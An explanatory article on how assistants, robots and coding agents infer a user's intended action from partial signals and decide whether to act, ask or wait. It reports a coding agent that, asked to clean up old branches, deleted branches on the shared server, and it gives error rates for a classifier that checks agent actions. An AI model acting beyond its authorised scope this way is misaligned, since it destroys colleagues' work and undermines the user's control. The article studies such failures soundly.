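# How assistants complete a user's intended action from partial signals

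## What it means to complete someone's action

Many computer systems act on less than a full instruction. A phone keyboard proposes a word after three letters, and a robot arm moves towards a cup after a nudge on a joystick. The system estimates what the person means to do and supplies some or all of the rest. The idea goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when Warren Teitelman wrote a package for the programming language Lisp called DWIM, short for "do what I mean". It corrected programming errors automatically or with a little help from the programmer. Critics complained that it handled only the typing mistakes Teitelman tended to make.

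The guesses have since become much larger. A programmer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files), to "clean up old branches". In Git, the program most software teams use to track versions, a branch is a named line of work, and a long project collects dozens of them. The agent listed the remote branches, which are on the team's shared server, built a search pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the case from an internal log, points out that the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

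Besides location, the request left open which branches counted as "old" and what "clean up" meant. Git has no category of old branches. The programmer might have meant branches nobody had touched for six months, or branches whose work had already gone into the main version. Git can list merged branches, which its manual describes as safe to delete, but the list depends on which branch they are compared with. By default, that is the branch currently open. "Clean up" could mean "delete these" or "show me what is there and I'll decide". Git's ordinary delete command works only on a branch whose work exists elsewhere, but the forced version also deletes unmerged work.

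The partial signal is what the user has given so far, in this case four words. It is partial because it fits more than one intended action. The intended action is what the user means to do now, such as deleting the merged branches on this laptop. The completion is the part of the action that the system supplies, whether it offers that part for the user to accept or carries it out without asking. Extrapolation is how far a completion goes beyond what the signal determines. Listing the merged branches on the laptop requires very little extrapolation, since almost any reading of the request would start with that step. An agent that deletes branches from the server by name pattern extrapolates a lot, because it chose the place, the criterion and the operation.

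### Command, intention, goal and interests

Doing what the user wanted can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six possible targets for an AI system, ranging from plain instructions to moral values. The most important ones for completing an action are the literal command, the intended action and the user's interests. For coding agents, the wider goal that the action serves must be added, since an agent can pursue that goal by means the user never had in mind.

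A command's literal meaning is a poor guide to what the user intends. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and a boat-racing game in which an artificial agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. Similarly, no programmer who typed "clean up old branches" would mean a two-year-old branch from which the team still ships security fixes, though the literal command includes it.

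Aiming at the intended action deals with this problem, but the intention itself may be incomplete. Gabriel mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are typically partial plans, with details that people fill in later. The programmer may never have thought about the server. If so, there is no fact about whether they meant the remote branches, and the system can't infer one. It can estimate what the programmer would decide if asked, or it can ask.

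Suppose the wider goal is a project that new colleagues can find their way around. Deleting stale branches would help, as would renaming the remaining ones or changing the server's settings so that branches are deleted after every merge. But an agent that did all this would have done several things nobody requested. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, rules this out. An assistant may consider a user's long-term goals and give advice, but it may not pursue goals on its own initiative unless the instructions state or logically require them. For example, if a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest what to say but may not message the peer itself.

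A user's interests differ from all of these when the user is wrong about something. Suppose the programmer really does want to delete a particular branch but has forgotten that it holds the only copy of a week's work. Deleting it would follow the command and the intention, but keeping it would be better for the programmer. Such cases are common enough that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers preferences an insufficient guide for AI systems, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people learn to want less when they have had little). Yet a system that acts on its own view of someone's interests can be wrong about them, and Gabriel adds that I am not entitled to something just because it is good for me. The branch might belong to a colleague, for example. Under OpenAI's middle course, the assistant may push back when a request seems to run against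 the user's interests, but it respects the user's final decision and stays within the agreed limits even when exceeding them looks beneficial. In the branch example, the assistant would point out the unmerged work, then delete the branch if the programmer still wanted it gone.

The intended action is probably the most workable target for a completion, but the other three are still useful. The user's wording is evidence of the intention, their goal helps the assistant choose between readings, and a threat to their interests is a reason to tell them before acting.

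### What the systems receive and supply

Predictive text uses the letters typed so far and the words before them to suggest the rest of the word or the next few words, usually as choices above the keyboard. Autocorrection, a related feature, replaces a word the user has already typed.

Code completion does much the same in a programmer's editor, but it can use more context, including the code on both sides of the cursor and often other files in the project. It suggests anything from the end of a variable's name to a complete function, typically in grey text that the programmer can accept with one key.

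Coding agents receive a request in ordinary language and decide nearly everything else, including which files to read, which commands to run and when to stop. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) names Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as agents that run on developers' machines with access to the command line, files and network. Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer both its task and its authorised scope, which is the set of actions the user has permitted, expressly or by implication. An agent can complete the task correctly and still do damage by acting outside that scope.

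With a shared-control robot, the signal is a movement. The user pushes a joystick, or sips and puffs on a tube if they cannot use their hands, and the robot adds the parts of the motion that this coarse signal cannot specify. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes one arrangement in which the person positions the robot's hand while the machine controls its orientation or grip force. Both can act at once, so the user keeps signaling while the robot is already completing the action.

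Neuroprostheses restore lost movement or speech by reading the activity of the nervous system. Some use electrodes implanted in the brain, while other interfaces record from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or the muscles (electromyography, or EMG). Farhadi and colleagues describe such signals as noisy, low in bandwidth, and considerably variable both between people and within one person. The system must interpret the activity as a cursor movement, a grasp or a word before it can complete the user's action. A wrong result may therefore come from misreading the signal, even when the system's expectations about the user were sound.

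Communication aids serve people who cannot speak, or whose speech others find hard to follow. The user picks letters or symbols, perhaps by gaze or with a single switch, and the aid suggests words or whole sentences and speaks the result aloud. Selection can be very slow, so long completions are valuable, but a wrong one is awkward because listeners will assume the sentence is the user's own.

### Suggestions and direct actions

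A suggestion has no effect until the user accepts it, whereas a direct action takes effect immediately and the user can only stop it or try to reverse it. The same inference can lead to either. For example, a keyboard that detects "teh" as a probable misspelling of "the" can show "the" above the keys or replace the word. The user can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance, but a bad replacement stays in the message unless the user notices it.

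Some systems cannot wait for the user to approve each action. A robot arm may adjust its path many times a second, and a user who had to approve every adjustment would gain little from the help. Coding agents can wait, and by default Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, so those actions are only suggestions until the user approves them. But Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most of the proposals may have deserved approval. Still, suggestions protect users only to the extent that they read them, and if a user approves everything, the agent is in effect acting directly.

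### Whether a completion can be undone

Reversibility is a separate matter from acceptance. Autocorrection acts without asking and the user can put the old word back, while an email that the user approved and sent is gone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of an agent into four classes:

- Actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- Reversible actions, which have an exact inverse. Creating a file is one, since the agent can delete it again.
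- Compensable actions, which have no exact inverse but allow an acceptable repair: a correction after a mistaken email, or a cancelled ticket with a fee.
- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment or the deletion of data that had no backup.

The classes matter because users change their minds. Someone watching an agent's early results may realise that the direction is wrong or that they left out a constraint. If the agent has only read files, it can accommodate the change without penalty. If it has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new wish, some penalty is unavoidable. If it has taken a conflicting irreversible action, such as sending an email, it cannot satisfy the new wish in full. Zhai and colleagues say in their proof that this follows directly from the definitions. Better planning cannot undo an irreversible action, so a more capable model does not remove the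 problem.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that each type of action belongs permanently to one class. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Deleting a branch may or may not meet these conditions, depending on the circumstances. A branch is a pointer to a saved version of the project. Anyone who noted that version's identifier can recreate the branch with one command, provided Git has not discarded the version. Git's own record of where the branch pointed doesn't help, because Git deletes it with the branch. On the hosting service GitHub, a user can restore a deleted branch that belonged to a closed pull request (a proposal to merge the branch), according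 to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*. So Anthropic's description of the agent's deletion as irreversible would be right for some remote branches and too strong for others. If the agent had saved the identifiers first, its mistake would have been much easier to repair.

Undoing an action can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original contents but wiped out edits that someone else had made since. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created could erase a row that someone else added later, even though the database would look as it did before the agent acted. People also find reversibility hard to judge in advance. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings in the pair's draft register of agent tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 matched the register and 67 were more severe. This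 was one coauthor's assisted review, so it doesn't establish an error rate, but it suggests treating a "reversible" label with some suspicion.

### Doing too little and doing too much

An assistant can fail by not doing something the user intended, or by doing something the user didn't intend. An agent that deletes only local branches does too little if the programmer also wanted the server tidied, and one that deletes remote branches does too much if the programmer meant only the laptop. Anthropic distinguishes two causes of doing too much. The agent may understand the goal but take more initiative than the user would approve, or it may misjudge what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared branch for its own.

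Making an assistant less likely to do too little tends to make it more likely to do too much, because users with different intentions send the same signal. Suppose a hundred programmers type "clean up old branches" in identical circumstances, and seventy mean only their own machine while thirty mean the server too. An agent that always stays local fails thirty people, and one that always includes the server fails seventy. No rule based only on the words and the circumstances can satisfy both groups. Making the agent bolder or more cautious on the same evidence mostly changes which users it fails. More information can reduce both errors, as can better use of the information already available.

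Anthropic's classifier, a second model that checks an agent's actions before they run, illustrates the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. Its fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. A slower second stage reconsidered the actions that the first had flagged. With both stages running, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage could not reduce the misses, since it can only release actions that the first has stopped. The size of the increase is less certain because the test set had only 52 dangerous actions.

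The two errors, doing too little and doing too much, seldom cause equal harm. A programmer whose agent left the server alone can ask again, but a colleague whose unmerged work was deleted may be unable to recover it. This is a reason to prefer completions that are easy to reverse. OpenAI applies it to a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. That is sensible protection against a mistake, but a user who did mean to delete them may find the question tiresome. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that avoiding irreversible steps has to be balanced against finishing the task quickly and effectively. The *Model Spec* also warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions can train users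 to confirm everything, including a deletion they would have wanted to stop.

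## How a system infers the intended action

In most research on inferring a user's intention, the system assigns a probability to each goal on a list of candidates and revises the probabilities whenever the user does something. These goals are usually immediate, such as picking up a mug, so they correspond to the intended action rather than the wider purpose behind it.

### Bayes' rule and the noisily rational user

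The revision follows Bayes' rule:

P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g) P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) P(g′)

Here g is a candidate goal, s is the current situation (such as the positions of the robot arm and the objects) and a is the user's latest action. P(g) is the prior, the goal's probability before this action. P(a | s, g) is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the user had that goal. Dividing by the sum over every candidate goal g′ makes the new probabilities add up to one. P(g | s, a) is the posterior, which becomes the prior when the next action arrives. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes this repeated updating as part of the standard design for shared-control robots.

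To compute the likelihood, the system needs a model of how people act. People overshoot and get distracted, so one clumsy movement shouldn't rule a goal out. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann-rational. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a to someone with goal g in situation s, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every action a′ that the user could have taken. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the user picks better actions. When β is zero, the user picks at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the best action. For example, if someone with two options picks the better one 60% of the time, doubling β raises that to about 69%.

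Researchers measure value in different ways. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) measures how much closer a movement brings the arm to the goal and subtracts a penalty for effort. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction of the user's joystick with the direction the robot would take by itself for each goal, and assigns a higher likelihood when the two match more closely.

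### The mug and the pill bottle

Suppose an assistive arm is in front of a mug and a pill bottle. Its user drinks far more often than they take pills, so the system assigns the mug a prior probability of 0.8 and the bottle 0.2. The user pushes the joystick towards the bottle. Because the objects are close together and the user's hand is unsteady, the system's model assigns such a push a probability of 0.6 if the user wants the bottle and 0.3 if they want the mug.

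Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the bottle and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the mug. The bottle's new probability is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 1/3. The mug is still twice as likely, even though the user pushed towards the bottle. Each further push doubles the bottle's odds, so its probability is 1/2 after two pushes and 2/3 after three.

On a hundred such occasions, the user would want the mug on eighty and the bottle on twenty. The first push would go towards the bottle on 24 of the mug occasions and 12 of the bottle occasions. A system that then fetches the mug is right 24 times out of 36, which is the best it can do after one push. The 12 failures are all the occasions on which the user wanted the bottle and pushed towards it. When the signal is weak, the system's guess depends mostly on the prior, so the intentions it most often misreads are the unusual ones.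 With a clearer signal, one push could be enough to identify the bottle. If someone who wanted the mug would push towards the bottle only 3% of the time, a single push towards the bottle would raise its probability to 5/6.

The arithmetic also assumes that each push is separate evidence. A joystick held to one side for a second can produce dozens of readings, and a system that multiplied them together would give one goal a probability near 1 after a single movement. Fu and colleagues limit this overconfidence by capping every goal's probability at 0.95.

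### Assistance games

An assistance game combines inferring a human's goal with choosing how to help. The human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The machine's best strategy earns the most reward on average across the goals the human might have, weighted by how likely each goal is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch, to ask, or to start with work that almost any goal would require. In principle, it can also have a reason to disobey a command if it infers that the command doesn't serve the human's goal.

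The problem is hard to compute because the machine has to plan for every possible goal and every way the human might respond. Earlier studies mostly used about ten possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The task is set in the block-building game Minecraft, where a human player sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant sees only what the player does. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

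A standard trial-and-error learning method failed at this because almost every block the assistant placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting: a neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare sequences of moves. The design extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go. With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method. It also reduced the human's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158.

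Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitation-trained assistant was a small model trained inside the game, so the study doesn't show how AssistanceZero would compare with a current language-model assistant.

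The participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the others that shared the mistake. Such a small signal was enough because houses are regular. The assistant had learned from other houses in the same collection, so a player who wanted a ragged wall would probably have the same problem as the user who wants the pill bottle.

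### Combining words with actions

Users often speak as well as move, and neither signal may be clear alone. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, treat a sentence as further evidence with its own likelihood. Their method assumes that the human has a joint plan, covering both what they will do and what the assistant should do. The human carries out their own part and sometimes mentions a piece of the plan aloud. For each candidate goal, the system works out such a plan and then computes:

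P(goal, plan | movements, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(movements | plan) × P(words | plan)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The noisily rational model gives the probability of the movements, and a language model gives the probability that someone with this plan would use these words.

In one test, a player in a grid of locked doors asks for a red key when there are three. The player's route shows which gem they are heading for, and so which key they need. Another player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and the assistant collects both. In a simulated kitchen, someone puts out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, and the system infers that they want three of each.

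The method leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence. If it included them, an assistant that had stood still so far might infer that the human's goal required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed each of 100 people fifteen of the key-and-door puzzles and asked which gems the player might want and how the robot should help. The system's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the help. The correlation for the goal was 0.74 for a version that used only the words and 0.15 for one that used only the movements. The full system also gave the true goal a higher probability (0.74) than the people did (0.67).

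These are strong results, but the researchers scripted the player's moves and the raters were onlookers. The study therefore shows that the method's inferences closely resemble those of bystanders, but it does not show that the method can recover what a real speaker had in mind. The puzzles also had only four possible goals, all with equal priors, so no intention was unusual.

Listing every possible goal becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a neural network instead proposes twenty likely goals based on what has changed in the home so far. A planner then predicts what a person with each goal would do next. The system drops a goal when the person does something outside the plan predicted for that goal, and the network makes new proposals when none are left. In simulated homes with several hundred possible goals, such as laying a table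 for three, this method sped up the work more than any of the alternatives. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones made the inferences much worse, and removing the planner's check made the help less effective. NOPA also outperformed a helper based on empowerment, which keeps many goals within the person's reach without inferring any. In a trial with ten human participants, NOPA and two simpler helpers ranked in the same order as in the simulations.

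### When the user acts to be understood

People who know that a machine is interpreting them may choose actions that make their intention clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much difference this can make, using an example in which two blocks are already stacked and a person and a robot will each add one. The person wants either a squat shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top.

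Someone who wants the squat shape must put their block at the side, but someone who wants the tall shape can start in either place. A robot that assumes people think only about the building task therefore gives a side block a probability of 1 under the squat goal and 1/2 under the tall one. If the prior probability of the squat goal is b, its probability after a side block is 2b / (1 + b).

The likelihoods are two to one, as they were for the pill bottle, so the probability that the person wants the squat shape again rises only from 0.2 to 1/3. The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. It would also have completed the tall shape if the person had started on top, so the person cannot get the squat one whenever b is below 1/3. A higher β doesn't help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational person.

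The problem disappears if people consider how the robot will respond. Someone who wants the tall shape has a slight reason to start on top, because a side block might lead the robot to add a second one there, while someone who wants the squat shape still has to start at the side. A robot that expects this reasoning can infer from a side block that the person wants the squat shape, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a person pedagogic and such a robot pragmatic, and they prove that a single move can then be enough to identify the intended shape.

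The proof requires that every goal have its own signal and that giving the signal not leave the person worse off. The tall shape meets the second condition because starting on top is as good a way to build it as any, but a user with a tremor may have no distinct movement available to signal the pill bottle. The person must also be close to perfectly rational, since the reason to start on top can be too small to affect ordinary behaviour. The pair tested the result by calculation, without human participants.

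Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that mistaking an ordinary user for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary user. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may cross the grass. A teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so a robot that expects teaching will see someone on the pavement and infer that the grass is forbidden, even if that person just happened to walk there. In data from 60 people, treating people as ordinary users worked slightly better even when they were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan explain this result by suggesting that people vary in how much they teach, and further tests supported their explanation.

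Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, so people have more control over the outcome even if the model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, suppose that eighty of a hundred people who don't know the convention want the tall shape, and that half of those eighty start at the side. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it builds the wrong shape for twenty people, while the pragmatic robot does so for forty. Once everyone has learned the convention, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone, but the literal one is still wrong for twenty. This suggests that pragmatic reading suits people who use a system often enough to learn how it will interpret their actions.

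### When the true goal is not on the list

If the user's goal is missing from the list of candidates, the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to one, so a wrong goal can look almost certain. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) notes that even methods that track uncertainty estimate which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, had 18 people steer a robot arm to an object that stood behind and between two others. The assisting system's list of possible targets included only the other two. It pulled the arm towards one and then the other while the user struggled to steer past them, and one participant decided the task was impossible. People did significantly better without assistance. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 with the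 system and 1.6 without it, and nobody preferred the system. They could finish only because it never took more than 80% of the control. Its confidence score gave nearness to an object more than twice the weight of the user's command, so a different weighting might have done less harm. But *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a similar deadlock, in which the user wanted to open a drawer but the robot's list included only a notepad and a tape.

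One remedy for an incomplete list of goals is to build the list on the spot. Belsare and colleagues' system treats every object its camera detects as a candidate, and it was significantly faster on the same task than the system with the incomplete list. Another remedy is to allow for the possibility that the user's goal isn't on the list. The method in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) checks how well the most likely goal explains the user's input, and returns full control to the user if the fit is poor.

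Fu and colleagues combine the two. A language model keeps generating possible goals during the task, and the user regains full control when their input points away from all of them. Eleven of twelve participants preferred this to three alternatives, including the joystick alone. Participants took about as long as with the joystick alone but spent less of that time steering.

An open-ended list can leave out unusual goals. Fu and colleagues' system collects proposals until it estimates that 95% of any further ones would be repeats, then discards those that came up only once. This estimate measures how thoroughly the system has sampled the language model's proposals, which may not include the user's goal. A goal missing from the list has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however often the user pushes towards it. The check for "none of these" would also miss some cases.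 In Belsare and colleagues' task, the hidden object stood between two known ones, so a push towards it would have matched both fairly well. According to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), the top candidate also often switches back and forth when models that interpret images and text rank the list.

### When the model of the user is wrong

The noisily rational model assumes that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. But many real mistakes have a pattern. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) notes that physical limitations make people with motor impairments more likely to issue commands they didn't intend. If someone's hand drifts left whenever they push forward, the system will count each push as evidence for whatever object is on the left, so further pushes will make it more confident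 in the wrong object instead of correcting the error.

Errors of judgement cause similar trouble. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better. In these simulations, the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did, since a system with the right model of a person's bias could often still work out what they wanted. Adjusting β to the individual helps, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that it can't always capture a systematic bias. That makes sense, since β expresses how often someone errs, not in which direction.

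Laidlaw and colleagues found the same weakness in Minecraft. They compared eight models of the human player. The two that only maximised reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%, and the assistants trained with those two models performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players. The recordings used for imitation covered only five people in 18 sessions, so a little evidence about actual behaviour helped more than assuming that people are rational. *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates an individual user's memory limits from their actions, though so far only with simulated users.

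No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small difference between the model and a person's real behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred preferences. But this requires the model to be wrong about exactly the actions that the system observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also prove that if behaviour changes smoothly enough as preferences change, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most 2/c times the model's average error. The constant c is larger when actions distinguish more sharply between preferences, and the model's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour, a standard measure of how far apart two probability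 distributions are.

The encouraging result covers preferences that vary on a continuous scale, and a choice between two objects is more sensitive to error. After two pushes the mug and the bottle are equally likely, so the slightest error in the likelihoods decides which one the arm fetches. A limit on the error also doesn't mean that every improvement to the model will help. Milli and Dragan found that a model that predicted people's actions better could lead to worse inferences about their goals. A designer who refines the user model therefore has to check the inferred goals as well as how accurately the model predicts the next push.

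## How far a completion should go

After estimating how probable each goal is, a system still has to choose what to do. If there is a two-thirds probability that a user wants the mug, a robot arm can reasonably fetch it, since a mistake wastes a few seconds, but the same probability wouldn't justify deleting a colleague's code branch.

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a general rule for deciding how far an assistant should go. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant for the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it filled in an appointment, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

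### The threshold for acting

There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the system either acts or waits. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

value of acting = p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × U(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(wait, unwanted)

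The system should act when the first value is larger. Let B be the benefit of a right act, which is how much better acting is than waiting when the user wants the service. Let C be the cost of a wrong act, which is how much worse acting is than waiting when they don't. Acting is then better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

p > C / (C + B)

If a correct action does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the threshold is 0.5, so the system should act whenever its guess is more likely than not to be right. If a wrong action does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.99.

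In the earlier example, thirty of a hundred programmers who typed "clean up old branches" wanted the server tidied too, so p is 0.3. Deleting the remote branches is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong deletion is less than 3/7 of the benefit from a right one. The harm can easily be far greater, so the agent should leave the server alone.

The threshold changes with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and less annoying on a large screen, which lowers it. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant fails to help, so the threshold falls. LookOut also waited longer to offer help with longer messages, because Horvitz found that people spent more time on them before they were ready for help with scheduling.

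A system can also reduce the harm of a mistake by choosing a different action. When LookOut couldn't identify a date, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. A wrong week is easier to correct than a wrong appointment, so this step needs less confidence. Similarly, if saving the branches' identifiers first cut the harm of a wrong deletion from 99 to 4, the confidence threshold would fall from 0.99 to 0.8.

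### When a question is worth its cost

Asking is a third option, usually better than acting wrongly but worse than acting rightly without a question. Let p be the probability that the act is right. Compared with doing nothing, suppose a right act is worth 1, a wrong act is worth −C, and asking a question subtracts a. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking is worth p − a on average, while acting without asking is worth p − (1 − p)C.

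Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, a the penalty for asking, and C the penalty for a wrong act, with a correct act worth 1. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above a, and it beats acting when p is below 1 − a/C. If a is 0.1 and C is 1, the system should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If C is 99, the upper limit rises to about 0.999, so a system that is 99% sure should still ask. But if a is 0.5 or more and C is only 1, asking is never the best choice. These results also depend on users reading the question before they answer, which they may not do.

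With more than two possible goals, or several possible questions, the same reasoning needs a more general form. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the best the system can expect to do now with the best it can expect to do after hearing the answer:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

The system asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts when no question is worth asking. For example, after one push towards the pill bottle, the mug still had a 2/3 probability of being the object the user wanted. If fetching the right object is worth 1 and fetching the wrong one 0, fetching the mug now has an expected value of 2/3. Asking which object the user wants would raise that to 1, so the question is worth asking if its burden is less than 1/3. Asking what the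 user plans to drink would be worth nothing if the arm would fetch the same mug whatever the answer.

Some systems instead choose the question that removes the most uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that this is a special case of the value-of-information calculation, in which reducing uncertainty replaces the reward for the task. Such a system may ask a question whose answer makes no difference to what it does.

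Dong and colleagues tested their rule on four tasks, including a version of Twenty Questions. A language model had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or diagnose one of 15 diseases, for 10. They compared the rule with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reported enough confidence. The alternatives had an advantage, since the researchers picked the best setting for each cost after seeing the scores. These are the results for one of the two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

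| Cost of each question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Across all the tasks, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But at the highest penalty for asking in the table, it did worse than never asking, which scored zero. This shouldn't happen if the model's probabilities are accurate, because the rule permits a question only when its expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

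A system following the rule can also ask too few questions, because the rule counts only the benefit of the next one. Suppose all 100 animals seem equally likely. A guess is right 1% of the time, and after any yes-or-no question it would be right 2% of the time, so the question is worth 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the system guesses immediately. Yet seven questions that each halved the list would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35, leaving a gain of 0.65. A one-step rule therefore suits requests with one or two gaps better than requests that need a conversation.

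Treating every question as equally burdensome is also a simplification. When one person supervises several agents, a question about one task takes attention that another task may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) therefore treats searching for the missing information as an alternative to asking, and lets an agent keep working while it waits for an answer.

How useful a question is also depends on when the agent asks it. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared coding agents that had to finish questioning a client before they wrote any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and three. Late answers may have kept disrupting decisions the agent had already made. However, some questions can't come first because they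 depend on what the agent finds as it works, such as a branch that contains unmerged work.

### Showing or hiding a code suggestion

A code suggestion interrupts less than a question, but the programmer still has to read it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, applied Horvitz's analysis to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code when a programmer pauses. If the suggestion appears without delay, it saves time on average when:

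P(accept) > checking time / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a programmer needs 3 seconds to check a suggestion, 20 seconds to write the code unaided and 5 seconds to edit an accepted suggestion. Showing the suggestion saves time on average if the probability of acceptance is above 3 / (20 − 5), or 0.2. This is Horvitz's rule again, with 3 seconds lost on an unwanted suggestion and 12 saved on a wanted one. So it can make sense to show suggestions that programmers will usually reject.

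Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict the checking time well enough to use the full formula, so they predicted only whether programmers would accept a suggestion, using records of about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. Their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. In a smaller dataset from 21 programmers, knowing what the person was doing at the time, such as thinking or reading documentation, raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%.

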